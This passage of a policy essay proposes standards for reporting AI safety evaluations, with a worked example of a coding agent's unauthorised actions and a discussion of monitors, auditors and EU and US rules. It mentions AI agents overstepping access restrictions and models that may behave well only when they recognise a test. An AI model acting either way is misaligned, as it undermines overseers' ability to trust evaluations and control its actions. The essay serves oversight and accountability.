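| Any overlap with training | Practice on similar scenarios can improve the score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere |
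| Instructions, tools, safeguards and length of runs | A model that passes for half an hour may fail later |
| Failures and trials for both models, with intervals | "95%" could rest on 4 failures or 4,000 |
| How often the grader misses failures or raises false alarms | When failures are rare, most alarms may be false |
| Signs that the model recognised the test, and its failure rate with and without them | Good behaviour may depend on recognition |
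| Amount of use since release, length of monitoring and chance of noticing a failure | A quiet period means little if few people used the model or nobody was looking |
| Changes since the test | The result belongs to the version tested |
| A forecast for real use, with a date for checking it | Readers can find out whether the test predicted anything |

The first item in the table requires the most judgement. Anthropic has written that designing tests of agents involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom". A developer that tried ten sets of tasks and published results only from the most flattering set could fill in the rest of the table accurately and still mislead readers. It should therefore also report how many versions of the test it tried.

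The forecast is the least common item in current practice, although OpenAI has shown that it can be done by preregistering forecasts. In a related provision, the EU code requires a company to state the foreseeable conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold, and to leave a safety margin for errors in its assessments. The code lists the past accuracy of similar assessments as one consideration, and nobody can know that accuracy without checking old forecasts.

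### One claim, rewritten

Suppose a developer announces that safety training has cut its coding agent's unauthorised actions by 95%. A full report might read as follows, using invented numbers.

> In a test of 400 coding tasks, the new model took an unauthorised action in 4 (1%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 2.5%) and the previous model in 80 (20%, from 16% to 24%), a fall of 95% (from about 86% to 98%). The developer drew the tasks at random from recent staff work in which an agent had met an access restriction, as happens in about 2% of staff tasks. The sample contains no customers' tasks, and the developer ran only one version of the test. The training data included other tasks with access restrictions, but none of these 400. Both models had the standard instructions and tools, but not the monitor that can stop a session. Runs lasted at most two hours, while some staff tasks last more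 than a day. A grading model flagged six of the new model's runs, and people confirmed four as failures. People also read 200 of the 394 runs it had passed and found no failures, but as many as four could remain among the other 194. The same checks on the previous model's runs found no missed failures. The new model mentioned a possible test in 120 runs and the previous model in 40. In runs without such a remark, failures fell by 93%, from 76 of 360 to 4 of 280, though either model may have recognised the test without mentioning it. In a two-week trial, staff gave the new model 5,000 tasks, about 100 of which involved a restriction, and the monitor detected no unauthorised actions. Since the test, the developer has given the agent access to a database and has not repeated the test. The developer expects between 8 and 50 unauthorised actions in the first 100,000 customer tasks, including any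 that the monitor stops, assuming that customers' tasks involve restrictions as often as staff tasks do. It will publish the actual number by 1 March, whatever it is.

The report still includes the 95% figure, and readers can now see what it applies to. If unauthorised actions happen only when an agent meets a restriction, they have fallen from about 400 to 20 per 100,000 staff tasks. Four missed failures would lower the improvement from 95% to 90%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The two-hour limit and the untested database access are more serious gaps.

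The staff trial found no unauthorised actions, which strongly suggests that the new model is better than the previous one. At the previous model's rate of 20%, a monitor that noticed everything would have caught about 20. By the rule of three, however, the new model's rate could still be about 3%.

A press release has no room for all of this, but it could state that unauthorised actions fell from 80 to 4 in 400 coding tasks with access restrictions. This is slightly longer than the original claim but much harder to misunderstand.

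### Objections

Privacy is a good reason not to publish users' conversations, but most of the list requires only counts. A count can still identify someone if the category is very small, such as self-harm among the staff of one company, so developers should merge very small categories. Examples are harder to publish safely, but a developer can write an artificial one with the same structure as the real conversation, or use the conversation of someone who has given permission.

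Companies may also treat usage figures as a trade secret, since competitors could use them to learn how well a product sells. For many purposes, a developer could publish the number of conversations it examined without revealing the total. Where it needs to withhold something, the state laws offer a sensible model. In California, for example, a developer may redact trade secrets from the documents the law requires, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

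The concern that publishing results will help attackers is strongest for specific prompts and methods. Publishing a working jailbreak helps people use it, and publishing test questions can spoil the test. A failure rate for a broad category helps an attacker much less. It might show which of several models is the easiest target, but an attacker could find that out by trying them. For dangerous biology or hacking, it seems reasonable to publish failure rates and give the methods only to regulators and trusted testers.

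Some items are hard to report because they take a lot of time. People have to read hundreds of long agent runs, and estimating how many failures a monitor misses takes even longer. But the developer already knows the instructions, the tools, the number of trials and how it chose the tasks, so reporting them takes almost no effort. Small companies could report those and leave the more time-consuming items to developers with more users. California limits its requirement to summarise risk assessments to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the EU code allows smaller companies to give less detail.

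Gaming is the hardest problem. Once developers know what a report must contain, they can define a failure narrowly, choose an easy population or stop monitoring before the long sessions begin. Publishing the definitions and forecasts in advance makes this harder, because readers can see any later changes. Outside tests also help if the developer doesn't train on them. Under the EU code, a company needs the consent of the outside evaluators who help monitor its model before it can train on their inputs or outputs.

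Reporting rules may also reward companies for not looking for failures. A developer with a poor monitor will find fewer failures and publish a lower failure rate. Requiring developers to estimate in each report what share of failures they detect reduces this advantage. But developers also make that estimate themselves, which is one of the best reasons to let outsiders see some of the data.

### Who can check private data

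OpenAI, quoted by Engadget, wrote of its incident reports that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". People outside these companies can't yet examine the evidence for most of the figures discussed so far.

Members of the public can check arithmetic, compare reports and test released models. Occasionally they can also investigate a failure themselves. The researchers who uncovered the wiki incident didn't need OpenAI's records because they could work partly from the site's edit history. This was possible only because the agents had left their messages in a public place, and failures in private conversations leave no such trace.

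Under the EU code, independent evaluators get free access to a company's most capable released model, to its chain of thought where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The company can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. The access lets evaluators repeat a safety test and look for new failures, but they can't check how often the model fails in use because they don't get users' conversations. The AI Office sees the company's full report and can ask for additional random samples, but these also come from tests.

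In Illinois, auditors could in principle see records of real use if they reasonably needed them to judge whether a developer had complied. The developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid copying. The law bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and from making payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired may hesitate to challenge it.

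A bill before the US Congress would give outside reviewers a broader task than Illinois gives its auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Under the July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), licensed outside bodies would judge whether a very large developer's risk monitoring and safeguards are adequate. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own published framework require. A developer could follow a weak framework perfectly, so a judgement of adequacy would be more useful, if the reviewers have the skill and access to make it.

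An outside auditor could check a failure rate while reading few private conversations. It could run its own grader inside the developer's systems, on a random sample it has chosen, and take away only the counts. The auditor would need to confirm that the sample was drawn from all conversations, and to read at least some of the flagged replies to measure the grader's errors. If a sample of 100,000 replies produced about a hundred flags, a few people bound by confidentiality could read them in days.
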